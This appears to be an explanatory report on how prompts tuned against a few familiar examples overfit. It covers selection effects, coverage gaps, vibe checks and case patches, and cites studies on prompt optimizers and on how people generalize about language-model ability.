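# Example-Induced Bias in Prompt Design

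## What it means to build a prompt around familiar examples

Example-induced bias in prompt design arises when people write instructions for a language model around a few cases they know well, then take success on those cases as evidence about the whole task. The phrase is not an established technical term, but it covers several ideas that have established names. Sampling error is the chance difference between a sample and the population it came from, which tends to be larger in small samples. Overfitting happens when a solution matches the examples that shaped it so closely that it does worse on new ones. A selection effect makes the best of several attempts look better than it is, because someone chose it for its score. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used in development and the cases that turn up in use. Logicians call the everyday version of the mistake hasty generalization.

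### Prompts, demonstrations, optimizers and harnesses

A prompt is the written instructions, with any examples, that a developer gives a language model for a task. Most people know prompts from chat, where someone types a question and reads the answer. This report concerns prompts that a developer writes once and software then runs repeatedly on varying inputs. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025) call these "prompt programs" in *Prompts Are Programs Too!*. One of their examples is a prompt inside a video-meeting product that takes a transcript and an attendee's name and returns that person's to-do list. The developer will never see most of those transcripts, so anyone who says the prompt works is making a claim about inputs that nobody on the team has read.

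A demonstration, also called a few-shot example, is an input included in the prompt together with the answer the developer wants. Demonstrations are easy to confuse with development examples, which are the cases a team looks at while writing and revising the prompt. The team may include a development example in the prompt as a demonstration, or use it only to check the prompt.

A prompt optimizer is a program that rewrites a prompt to raise its score on a set of examples. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, describe one that uses two models. The solver does the task with the current prompt. The other model receives the solver's failures and successes along with the right answers, and proposes new wording for the next round. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) treats both manual tuning and automatic methods as a search through possible prompts for one with low error,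 and by that account a person who edits a prompt by hand is doing the same search more slowly.

A harness is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and controls its steps. It matters most for agents, systems in which a model takes a series of actions instead of giving a single answer. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness and divides the harness into six parts: what the model observes, what goes into its context, the control loop, the actions open to it, the store of state and files, and a layer that verifies and governs the work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "scaffold" as a synonym for harness, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions, tools and format that the model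 works from. The broad sense of harness is more useful here because a team can tune any of these parts against the same few tasks.

### How a prompt gets written

Developers usually write a first version of a prompt, try it on an input, notice something wrong in the output, change the wording and try again. The developers whom Liang and colleagues interviewed worked this way, often adding an explicit instruction to address the failure they had just seen. Anthropic's *Skill Creator*, which guides the company's Claude models in helping users write "skills" (reusable sets of instructions for a task), describes the same process. It calls for writing a draft, trying it on two or three realistic requests, revising it from the user's feedback, repeating until satisfied, and then testing again on a larger set of requests.

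Starting small is reasonable. Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skills for Claude* recommends working on a single challenging task until the model succeeds and only then broadening, because one hard task gives a faster signal than wide testing. *Skill Creator* gives a similar reason, that the user knows the examples "in and out" and can judge a new output quickly. It also warns that a skill that works only for those examples is "useless". Problems arise when a team skips the broader testing, or treats it as a formality because the earlier steps went so well.

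Suppose a team at an online shop wants a model to sort incoming customer emails as refund, delivery, account or other. (OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* has a similar example, in which a retailer's prompt labels customer questions as order status, return policy, technical issue, cancel order or other.) The team gathers 20 emails that its members know well and agrees on the right group for each. The first prompt gets several wrong, so the team repeatedly rewords and tests it, keeping whichever version does best. The ninth version sorts all 20 emails correctly, and the team gets ready to connect the prompt to the live inbox.

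The team now believes that because the prompt works on these cases, the model can do the task. This conclusion generalizes from a few cases to the whole task, and from one prompt's results to an ability of the model. OpenAI lists a similar habit among those to avoid, "vibe-based evals", where the whole evaluation strategy amounts to "it seems like it's working".

### Chance, selection and coverage

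The inference contains three separate errors. People treat them as one because each leads to a prompt that does worse in use than it did in development.

- Chance: the team has too few cases. A prompt that misplaces one email in ten would still sort 20 randomly drawn emails perfectly about one time in eight.
- Selection effect: the team used the cases to choose the prompt. The ninth version won because it did best on these 20 emails, and part of its lead may be luck that happened to fall on them.
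- Poor coverage: the cases are unlike the rest of the task. All 20 emails are in English and make a single request, while the inbox also holds emails in Spanish, and emails that ask for a refund and a new password together.

The task distribution is the full range of inputs the system will receive in use, with each kind in its real proportion. Coverage is the extent to which a set of examples includes those kinds of input.

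Machine learning has a well-known precedent for this division. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, that researchers had been competing on for almost ten years. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. To look for the cause, they split the difference in error between the old and new tests into three parts:

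$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})$$

Here $L$ is the error rate, $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ are the larger populations of images behind them. The difference $L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}$, called the adaptivity gap, corresponds to the selection effect: it measures how much tuning against the old test set lowered the models' error on that set relative to its population. The difference between the two populations, $L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}$, corresponds to coverage. The last term, $L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'}$, reflects chance in which images were drawn for the new test set.

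Chance could not explain the drop, since 10,000 new ImageNet images are enough to measure a model's accuracy to within about one point. The results also count against selection, the cause many people would have expected. If years of tuning had produced gains specific to the old test, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues instead found that each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the ranking of models hardly changed. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, which puts most of the drop under the distribution term.

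That conclusion does not apply to the email team, because twenty emails leave far more room for luck and selection than thousands of images do. But it does show that the most obvious source of error may not be the real one, and a team that corrects the wrong error will see no improvement.

These problems need different remedies. Adding emails reduces the role of chance. But if the team adds 500 from the same folder and keeps choosing between prompt versions by their scores on them, some selection effect remains, and the set still includes no Spanish. To remove the selection effect, the team needs held-out examples, which are cases that played no part in writing, revising or choosing the prompt. Held-out emails from the same folder have the same blind spots, though, and only adding emails of the missing kinds can fix those. OpenAI also has a name for this lapse, "biased design", meaning test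 data that do not reproduce the traffic a system receives. One remedy can also undo another. If the team adds Spanish emails to its development examples and rewords the prompt until it handles them correctly, coverage improves, but the score on Spanish emails now has a selection effect too.

### Overfitting when no weights change

A prompt overfits when it fits the examples used to develop it at the expense of new ones. The usual way to check for this is to measure the generalization gap, which is the score on development examples minus the score on held-out examples. If the email prompt correctly sorts all 20 development emails and 164 of 200 held-out emails, it scores 100% and 82%, a gap of 18 points.

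A gap of that size is a reason to suspect overfitting but does not prove it. A prompt that nobody ever revised would show a gap too if the first 20 emails happened to be easy. The figure also depends on where the fresh emails come from. *TextReg* (2026) defines the gap against a target distribution that differs from the one behind the training examples, and speaks of "prompt distributional overfitting" when optimization lowers the error on the training examples while that gap widens. A prompt in this condition may do well on held-out cases from the original source and still get worse on harder or related tasks. (Recht and colleagues use "generalization gap" more narrowly, for the chance term alone.)

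Two prompts with the same development score can have different gaps between their development and held-out scores. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports two prompts for judging whether evidence supports a claim. Both got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores differed by 8.34 points on 120 held-out examples. The team could not have used the development scores to choose the better prompt.

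The word "overfitting" comes from model training, in which a program adjusts the numbers inside a model, its weights, to reduce the error on a set of examples. Revising a prompt doesn't change the weights, but a prompt can still overfit, because the developer changes its text in response to examples and the text helps determine the output. Suppose one of the 20 emails asks about a late kettle, the model files it under "other", and a developer adds the line "emails about kettles are delivery questions". The prompt now contains the answer to that one email, and it will misdirect the next customer who wants a refund for a kettle.

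Mitra and Mahmud measured how much a prompt can absorb in this way. Their optimizer rewrites the prompt without changing the solver's weights. In one diagnostic run, the solver had to decide whether courtroom statements count as hearsay under US law. With the 64 test questions hidden from the optimizer, the number of correct answers rose from 44 to 47. When the optimizer received those same 64 questions as feedback, the number rose from 44 to 61. The exact size of this jump means little because it comes from a single run with an early version of the tool, but new wording alone raised accuracy from 69% to 95%.

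The main experiments hid the test questions from the optimizer and showed milder overfitting. Across 17 runs that ended with a revised prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions, which the optimizer received as feedback and used to choose between versions. On the test questions, it rose by 5.2 points, about two-thirds as much. Word-for-word copying does not seem to explain the gap. The optimizer's instructions forbade reusing any question's scenario, and a search for shared eight-word sequences found none in 16 of 19 final prompts and only stock phrases in the other three, although this search would have missed paraphrases.

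There is also a mathematical argument that a prompt can overfit. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, treat the prompt as the adjustable part of the system, in the place that weights occupy in ordinary learning theory. A prompt is a string of tokens, the word fragments a model works with. If the vocabulary has $T$ tokens, there are about $T^L$ prompts of length $L$, and the more prompts there are to choose from, the easier it is to find one that suits a given handful of examples. Count the model as successful on an example when its loss there, a measure of how improbable it makes the right answer, stays under some threshold. Yu and colleagues prove that, for $N$ examples drawn at random from the task, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every prompt of up to $L$ tokens satisfies

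$$|\text{success rate on the task} - \text{success rate on the examples}| \le \frac{\sqrt{8L\ln(T+1)} + \sqrt{0.5\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

A converse has also been proved. When the prompt is long enough relative to the number of examples, there is some model, task and prompt for which the model succeeds on nearly all the examples but almost never on the task as a whole. A guarantee that holds for every model and task therefore requires the number of examples to grow in proportion to the length of the prompt.

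For a prompt of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula requires about 1.8 million examples to keep the difference under 10 points with 95% confidence. With 20 emails, it allows any difference at all. Real prompts generalize much better than this worst case, presumably in part because developers write sensible English and do not search every possible string of tokens. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* derives tighter bounds from assumptions about which prompts are plausible. The email team's prompt may well work on the live inbox, but the fact that nobody retrained the model does not guarantee that it will.

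## Why a few successes look like general ability

The email team tried its prompt on 20 messages before trusting it, which is more than many people do. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can’t Prompt*, watched ten people with little experience of prompting try to improve a chatbot that gives cooking instructions. None of them had more than one or two conversations with the chatbot before starting on a fix, and most declared success once a fix had worked in a single case. The software they were given included a way to test prompts systematically, but none of them used it.

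A lack of programming experience does not explain this. Four of the ten participants were professional programmers and three were amateurs, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview with Qian Yang, one of the researchers. Such people presumably know that a program can run correctly once and fail on the next input. Yet they treated the model, GPT-3, as they would a person. They tended to be polite and were reluctant to repeat an instruction, even after the researchers told them that repetition helps. Schmidt Sciences distinguishes a brittle prompt, which works only for particular inputs, from an ineffective one, which rarely works at all. One good conversation is decent evidence against an ineffective prompt, but a brittle prompt can also produce one.

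### What experienced developers do

Those ten were new to prompting and used a 2020 model on a chatbot with no customers. The 20 developers Liang and colleagues interviewed had more practice, with a median of ten prompt programs each. Even so, 13 of them judged the model's behavior from individual outputs. Eleven looked at scores, and some did both. One developer tested a tool for summarizing voice memos by talking to a phone for ten minutes and checking whether the summary made sense. Another tried prompts by hand on three or four examples, and felt more confident after running them on 50 to 100. A third described thinking a prompt was "really good", then trying "a completely different set of inputs and it's just terrible".

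That third developer also claimed never to have been confident about predicting a model's behavior, and ten others expressed similar doubts. So overconfidence is only part of the problem. Developers can distrust their impression of a prompt and still have little else to go on when they decide whether to release it. Doubt also doesn't show them which cases their examples miss. Three of the 20, for example, had prompts that did worse in use with culturally diverse audiences.

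Informal testing is also common in companies with products on the market. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners about products ranging from clinical transcription to in-car voice control. Twelve began with "vibe checks", in which someone uses the system for a while and judges whether the output seems right. Seventeen of the 19 also collected feedback from users, and 15 consulted experts in the subject. But some interviewees described teams that tested only the "happy path", where everything goes as planned, or that launched a product without evaluating it.

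Microsoft's developers gave a similar account two years earlier. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 of them and surveyed many more for *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024). In the survey, 76.6% said they spend manual effort on testing, 46.5% said teams choose their metrics ad hoc, and 36.3% said teams lack proper evaluation or do it inconsistently. (Van der Maden and colleagues wrongly cite the 76.6% as the share of effort that goes into manual testing and the 36.3% as the share of teams that do have proper evaluation.) Fewer than 3% of recipients answered the survey, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

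One of the Microsoft interviewees described a habit that may make early success more convincing than it should be. Engineers are used to unit tests, small checks on ordinary code that must all pass before the code ships. Some treat a language model's test inputs the same way and work until every case passes. The interviewee was content to see 63 failures on a benchmark because they marked the limits of the system. The email team's work was finished by the unit-test standard once all 20 emails came out right, but by the interviewee's standard, the team could no longer learn from those emails where the prompt breaks.

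Practice has since become more systematic, at least among specialists. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents, which write and repair code with little supervision, and surveyed another 80. These teams increasingly decide how to evaluate an agent before they build it, and they use the results to guide each round of changes. "Without evaluation, you are completely blind," one of them said. Yet 18 of the 20 reported having no trustworthy signal of whether an agent's output was good, partly because teams judge agents by whatever tests already exist, even when those tests are out of date or reject a better solution than the one their writers had in mind. Such a team has many more cases than the cooking-chatbot testers had, but it too may have chosen them largely because they were easy to get.

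### The case for informal checks

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks may be "necessary adaptations" to the way language models behave, rather than a bad habit that better tools will cure. Published benchmarks are a poor guide to whether a general-purpose model suits a particular product. Many tasks have no single right answer, and the same prompt can give different outputs on different runs. Teams can seldom tell from a low score what to change, because the cause could be the prompt, the model, its settings or the retrieved documents. Of the 19 practitioners, 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One asked what a team is supposed to do with a score of 4.6 out of ten when nobody knows what caused it.

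A person reading outputs can notice a fault that nobody had thought to measure, and some of the interviewees built on this. One developer listed what he liked and disliked in generated text and turned the list into explicit criteria. Another used vibe checks to work out what to look for, then generated a larger batch of responses with different prompts, models and settings for users to rate. A designer of a writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for one character after another, read the lines aloud, and scored each out of ten in a large spreadsheet.

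This is a good argument for starting with informal checks but a weaker one for stopping there, and the best examples come from people who kept testing. The evidence is also limited to practitioners' accounts of their work, which show that they find vibe checks useful, but not that prompts that pass them go on to do well, because nobody tracked how the prompts performed in use. Much of the argument also rests on tasks like judging humor or tone, whereas sorting emails into four groups has right answers that a team can write down and count.

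A vibe check also depends on who does it. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all daily users of AI, and found that 82% had "vibe-tested" models. They also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news articles and videos. From the two sources, they concluded that people choose inputs that resemble their own work and judge the answers by their own criteria, such as clarity or how well an answer fits their way of working.

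To see how much these choices matter, Itzhak and colleagues automated both parts for coding problems. They wrote short descriptions of four kinds of user, from a beginner to an advanced programmer. A language model rewrote each problem as that user might put it, and other models judged pairs of answers from that user's perspective. For the beginner, a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with its smaller GPT-OSS-20B gave a win rate of 3% on the original problems and 77% on the personalized ones, so the preferred model changed. Rewording the problems without personalizing them gave 6%, so new wording alone did not cause the change. Both the users and the judges were simulated, and real beginners might have been less easily swayed. Still, the result suggests that two people can each do an honest, careful vibe check and reach opposite verdicts.

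That isn't a problem for someone picking a model for personal use, but a prompt developer is testing for strangers. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed a team whose chatbot seemed fine to its makers until a younger Black woman tried it and found it patronizing. Developers can also see a fault in behavior that a user likes. In sessions at another company, the engineers took the system's odd behavior for a bug, while the user was delighted because it was exactly what she or he wanted.

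The chance that a few trials will reveal a failure depends on how often the prompt fails. If it gets half of all inputs wrong, three randomly chosen trials will include at least one failure seven times out of eight. If it gets one input in ten wrong, three trials will include a failure only about a quarter of the time. A few successes are therefore weak evidence that a prompt is good, even though informal checks can quickly expose a bad one. In practice the odds are often worse, since people seldom pick their trials at random.

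A success proves only that the model can handle that input, and perhaps not every time, whereas a failure proves that the prompt can go wrong, however the tester found it. One of the agent builders whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed ran the same model with the same harness twice and got different scores. Successes can also go out of date. When a provider updates its model, a system may improve or get worse even though the team has changed nothing, and the outputs that first persuaded the team came from a model it no longer uses.

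### From one answer to the next

In Yang's example, someone asks ChatGPT three medical questions, gets three answers that sound correct, and concludes that it can give medical advice. She calls this inference very dangerous. But everyone who uses a language model has to make some inference like this, since nobody can try every question. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, set out to measure how people do it.

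They call the pattern the human generalization function and write it as

$$b(x \mid x', f).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x'$ is a question a person has seen it answer, and $x$ is one they have not seen it answer. The value $b$ is the person's belief, between 0 and 1, that the model will get $x$ right. Comparing $b$ with the person's belief before they saw the answer to $x'$ shows how much that answer changed their expectations about $x$.

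These beliefs matter because people use them to decide what to give the model. The usual way to score a model is to fix a set of questions and count the right answers. Vafa and colleagues instead let the questions depend on what people think the model can do:

$$\text{performance in use} = \sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x)).$$

The term $t(x, f(x))$ is 1 when the model answers $x$ correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and $h(x \mid f)$ is question $x$'s share of the model's work. A model can score badly on this measure because it can answer few questions correctly, or because people mostly give it questions it can't.

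This means that a more capable model can make more mistakes in use, which Vafa and colleagues illustrate with two imaginary models. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user sees that the first model is good only for arithmetic and uses it only for that, so it is always right. The user then sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem, concludes that it can do mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds come up equally often, the second model is right two-thirds of the time. Vafa and colleagues prove that a reversal like this is possible for any two models where one can answer everything the other can, as long as neither gets everything right or everything wrong.

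To find out how people generalize, researchers took 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two collections of test questions for language models, covering subjects that included law, literature, mathematics and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The survey produced 18,972 judgments. In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most answers didn't change anyone's estimate. The researchers therefore trained a program to pick pairs that were more likely to change estimates, so the final collection contains far more changes than random pairing would have produced.

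People generalized from one question to another when the two seemed related, rather than taking every success as a sign of general ability. The researchers estimated that seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy did little to change people's expectations about its arithmetic. These judgments were consistent enough that BERT, a small language model, could predict when a belief would change. Given one pair of questions that changed a belief and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right.

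The predictions also suggest that failures affect people's beliefs more than successes do. For randomly paired questions, the average predicted chance of a change in belief was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This ought to protect people from overconfidence, but developers lose much of that protection because of how they write prompts. When the email prompt gets a message wrong, the team rewrites the prompt until it gets that message right. All the failures then come from discarded versions, and the version the team is about to release has handled every message it was tried on correctly.

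People also generalize freely from material like these emails, because one customer email looks much like another. But a model can get very different results on questions that look similar. Vafa and colleagues report a case in which participants saw that Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, had correctly tracked the positions of three soccer players after a series of swaps. The participants became more confident that it would solve another puzzle about the same players with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong. In another case, it worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

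The study's best-known finding, that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are costly, has thinner evidence than its other findings. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' actual results, with a penalty for misplaced confidence that grew with the stakes. GPT-4 came first, with a score of 0.569, when a user would rely on a model at anything above a 50% chance of success, but last, with 0.379, when the user required 99%. At that level, however, all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, a narrow range for a comparison based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The expectations were also predicted by BERT, not collected from people who had used these models. The reversal is possible in theory, and the soccer puzzle shows how it could happen, but this experiment is weak evidence that it is common.

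### Judging a model as one would judge a person

The calculus example works because the second model's abilities come in an order that no student's would. Someone who can do multivariable calculus has almost certainly learned single-variable calculus first, so a teacher who saw a student solve the harder problem could safely skip the easier one. Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux studied this way of reasoning in *Human Learning about AI* (2024) and found that people project human difficulty onto AI. When a model fails at something people find easy, they conclude that it is poor in general, and when it succeeds at something people find hard, they expect it to manage the rest. Either conclusion can be wrong, because a task can be easier or harder for a model than for people.

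Projection can therefore make people too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. For a prompt developer, the optimistic mistake is more likely to go unnoticed. A team that underrates a model will keep testing or give the task to someone else. But after seeing its prompt handle a long, angry complaint about three separate orders, a team may see no reason to try a two-line message in Spanish.

On questions of taste or judgment, people may also project their own preferences onto a model. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make economic choices about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy. The participants then predicted what a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose.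 People who preferred a given option also tended to expect the model to choose it.

He and colleagues describe both errors in one formula. A person of type $\theta$, facing a problem $\omega$, expects the model to choose

$$\rho\, a(\omega,\theta) + (1-\rho)\,\bar a(\omega) + r\, b(\omega).$$

In this formula, $a(\omega,\theta)$ is the person's own best choice, $\bar a(\omega)$ is the average of everyone's best choices, and $b(\omega)$ is how far the model actually departs from that average. (This $b$ is unrelated to the belief $b$ above.) Someone with accurate expectations has $\rho = 0$ and $r = 1$. A higher $\rho$ means people read more of their own preferences into the model. A lower $r$ means they allow too little for how far it differs from people in general. The experiment found that people make both errors.

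People who had used AI more were not noticeably better at predicting its choices, and they projected their own preferences onto it about as much as others did. In a second version of the experiment, participants predicted what other people would choose and projected their own preferences to a similar extent. Their predictions about people were still much more accurate, presumably because other people do resemble them.

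If prompt developers make the same error, it would help explain why they never test some inputs. Suppose everyone on the email team would file a message that asks for both a refund and a new password under "refund", since money matters more. The answer is obvious to them, so it hardly seems worth checking. The instruction that settles it may be missing from the prompt for the same reason. One developer interviewed by Liang and colleagues had run into this problem, because people can infer unstated assumptions while a model needs them spelled out.

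A further line of research asks when a few right answers are enough to show understanding. Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks, Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan, in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), start from the fact that schools test people with short exams and mostly get away with it. Their explanation is that people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. A well-chosen set of questions can catch all of those ways, so that anyone who answers the whole set correctly must have grasped the concept. They call a minimal set of this kind a keystone. In symbols, let $F_h$ be all the ways in which people might interpret a concept, and let $f^*$ be the correct one. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which

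$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = f^*.$$

The guarantee covers only interpretations in $F_h$. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way no person would, answering every keystone question correctly but getting others wrong. The paper's term for this is "potemkin", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tested whether seven models could use concepts they had correctly defined, drawing 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time but often failed to apply them. On a scale adjusted so that 1 means doing no better than chance, the failure rate was 0.55 for recognizing examples of a concept, 0.40 for producing new ones, and 0.40 for editing a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

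A definition may not be a keystone even for people, since plenty of students can recite definitions they can't apply. The rates also don't apply to the email prompt, because the team watched the model do the actual job rather than asking it to define a refund. The idea behind the test still applies, though. If a new employee sorted 20 emails correctly, the shop would be right to trust that person with the inbox, because the mistakes a literate adult might still make are few and familiar. The same 20 emails are a weaker test of a model, which may still make mistakes that nobody on the team would think of.

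All these measurements used models that are now old. The most capable model that Vafa and colleagues tested was GPT-4, the potemkin study used models from 2024 and early 2025, and even the 2026 version of the experiment by He and colleagues relies on GPT-4o. Current models are far more capable, so their failure rates are probably different. The findings about people may last longer. He and colleagues expect people to keep projecting their own preferences however good the models become, because people with different tastes will still make different predictions about the same answer.

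### Why the tests stay close to home

Psychologists have described two tendencies that might help explain why developers pick such familiar cases. Peter Wason reported one of them in 1960. He told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but many students guessed something like "numbers going up by two", tried 8, 10, 12 and similar sets, heard each time that these fitted, and confidently announced their guess.

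Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that these students were following a positive test strategy, which means trying cases that should work if one's guess is right. They pointed out that this is often sensible and goes wrong only in certain situations. It went wrong for Wason's students because their guess was narrower than the rule, so every case that fitted the guess also fitted the rule. A prompt developer's guess, such as "this prompt sorts our customers' emails", is usually broader than the truth. Positive tests can expose that if the developer draws them from the whole inbox. The strategy misleads the email team only because they also have a narrow idea of what a customer email looks like.

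That narrow idea could come from design fixation, which David Jansson and Steven Smith described in 1991. They gave engineering designers a problem and showed some of them an example solution first. Those who had seen the example tended to reproduce its features, including its flaws. Similarly, a team that starts from 20 emails might invent test cases that resemble them.

Neither explanation has direct evidence from prompt developers. The studies described above recorded what developers did or said, but none varied the examples developers saw first or measured how they chose their tests. The cooking-chatbot testers' behavior fits a positive test strategy, but impatience would explain it just as well.

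Another explanation, with better evidence, is that developers often lack access to other cases. Privacy rules at Microsoft kept some of the people Nahar and colleagues interviewed from reading what customers typed or what the model replied. In the survey, 42.1% reported relying heavily on synthetic test data, often written by language models, because they had little access to real data. Several of the agent builders complained about the cost of testing, and one found it too expensive to run a full evaluation after every change. Teams like these need a way to get inputs they have not seen, and advice to keep an open mind will not help them much.

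## How fixing failures one by one narrows a prompt

The sixth version of the email team's prompt reads: "Sort each customer email into refund, delivery, account or other. Ignore signatures and quoted replies. Answer with the name of the group only." It gets 17 of the 20 development emails right, and the team works through the three failures one at a time.

- The first is the email about the late kettle, which the model files under "other". The team adds: "Emails about kettles are delivery questions."
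- A customer wants money back for a lamp that the courier left in the rain, and the model answers "delivery". The team adds: "If the courier damaged the item, choose refund."
- A customer can't log in to check on a refund and asks for a new password. The model answers "refund". The team adds: "If the customer mentions a password or logging in, choose account."

After each addition the team runs the 20 emails again, and the score goes up by one. The ninth version gets them all right and is about twice as long as the sixth.

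The new rules are case patches, which are rules that a developer adds to fix one observed failure and that apply to few other inputs. A customer then writes, "I logged in this morning and saw that you charged me twice for my towels. Please return the extra payment." The ninth version of the prompt puts this message under account because the customer mentioned logging in, although the sixth would have put it under refund.

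The login rule can easily cause more errors than it corrects. Suppose 110 of every 1,000 incoming emails mention a password or logging in. Of these, 80 are account questions and 30 are something else, and the sixth version got 75 of the 80 and 25 of the 30 right. A model that follows the login rule will get all 80 right and none of the 30. The rule corrects five errors and introduces 25, but the team sees only the improvement, because none of its 20 emails mentions logging in while asking for something else.

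One broader rule would have fixed all three failures: "Choose the group by what the customer wants the shop to do, not by the products or events the email mentions." It also gets the towels right. But it too would have scored 20 out of 20, so the team could not tell from the development score that it was better. It is also harder to think of, because a developer who fixes each failure before looking at the next may never notice that all three happened because the model was sorting by topic instead of by request.

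### Repairs that break other cases

Developers complain that a new rule can disable an old one. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) measured how often something similar happens in systems that revise their own prompts, retrieval settings or code after wrong answers. After revisions in two setups, the system failed 4 to 6% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Aiming a revision at the part that had failed fixed more errors but did not reliably reduce the number of new ones, because a revision targets one class of failures while the part it changes is used for every question. In another setup, two revisions that changed only the answer prompt lost 12.5% of the correct answers.

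The effect on accuracy is a simple balance. Let $p$ be the share of questions the system gets right before a revision, $r$ the share of its wrong answers that the revision repairs, and $h$ the share of its right answers that the revision breaks. Leaving aside answers that would have changed between runs anyway,

$$\text{change in accuracy} \approx (1-p)\,r - p\,h.$$

If a revision breaks 5% of right answers, a prompt that is 85% accurate loses about four points, and the revision has to fix 28% of the existing failures to offset the loss. At 95% accuracy, it has to fix 95% of them. Patching is therefore less likely to raise accuracy as a prompt improves, which is also when the remaining failures tend to be odd cases that people are tempted to patch.

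Seeing a failure also doesn't guarantee finding its cause. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) planted error-causing rules in a prompt, then gave an AI editor a failure and had it revise the prompt. When the failure came from a planted rule's category, the revision repaired at least half of that rule's failures in 44% of cases, compared with 16% for planted rules in other categories. The feedback helped, but most revisions still left more than half of the rule's failures unrepaired. One planted rule, about number words, survived all 11 revisions in a follow-up test, and 10 of 11 when the editor had more freedom to change it. The samples were small, and a person who knows the task may do better than these AI editors.

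### TextReg's account of narrow prompts

*TextReg* describes the same process in prompt optimizers and proposes a way to restrain it. In prompt distributional overfitting, the error on the training examples falls while the gap to a different target distribution widens. As this happens, the prompt usually gets longer and its rules get narrower.

The paper's example of narrowing comes from a task about counting objects. An instruction to list every item before giving the total helps with any input. By contrast, "When the input mentions tomatoes, count them as vegetables, not fruits" helps only with tomatoes. A rule's scope, $s(r)$, is its average relevance across the inputs the prompt should handle, from 0 to 1. Averaging over all the rules in a prompt $p$ gives $\bar s(p)$, and the prompt's "representational inefficiency" is

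$$I(p) = (\text{length of } p \text{ in tokens}) \times (1 - \bar s(p)).$$

Because the two factors multiply, a long prompt of broad rules scores low, and so does a short prompt with a few narrow rules.

For the email prompt, assume that the instructions to sort and to answer with the group name have a scope of 1, and that the one about signatures and quoted replies has a scope of 0.7. Give the kettle, courier and login rules scopes of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.11. The broader rule about what the customer wants gets 1. With lengths rounded to the nearest ten tokens, the results are:

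| Version of the email prompt | Tokens | Average scope | $I(p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before patching | 30 | 0.90 | 3 |
| With the three case patches | 60 | 0.475 | 31.5 |
| With the broader rule instead | 50 | 0.925 | 3.75 |

The patched prompt is only slightly longer than the one with the broader rule but about eight times as inefficient by this measure.

The formula is more useful for describing what goes wrong than as a score for a team to track. The scopes above are guesses, and *TextReg* doesn't measure scope numerically either. The method counts tokens exactly, but for scope it only asks a language model whether the latest revision made the rules narrower, broader or neither. The formula would also be easy to cheat. Adding three empty instructions like "Read the email carefully", at five tokens and a scope of 1 each, would lower the patched prompt's score from 31.5 to about 26 without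 improving the prompt.

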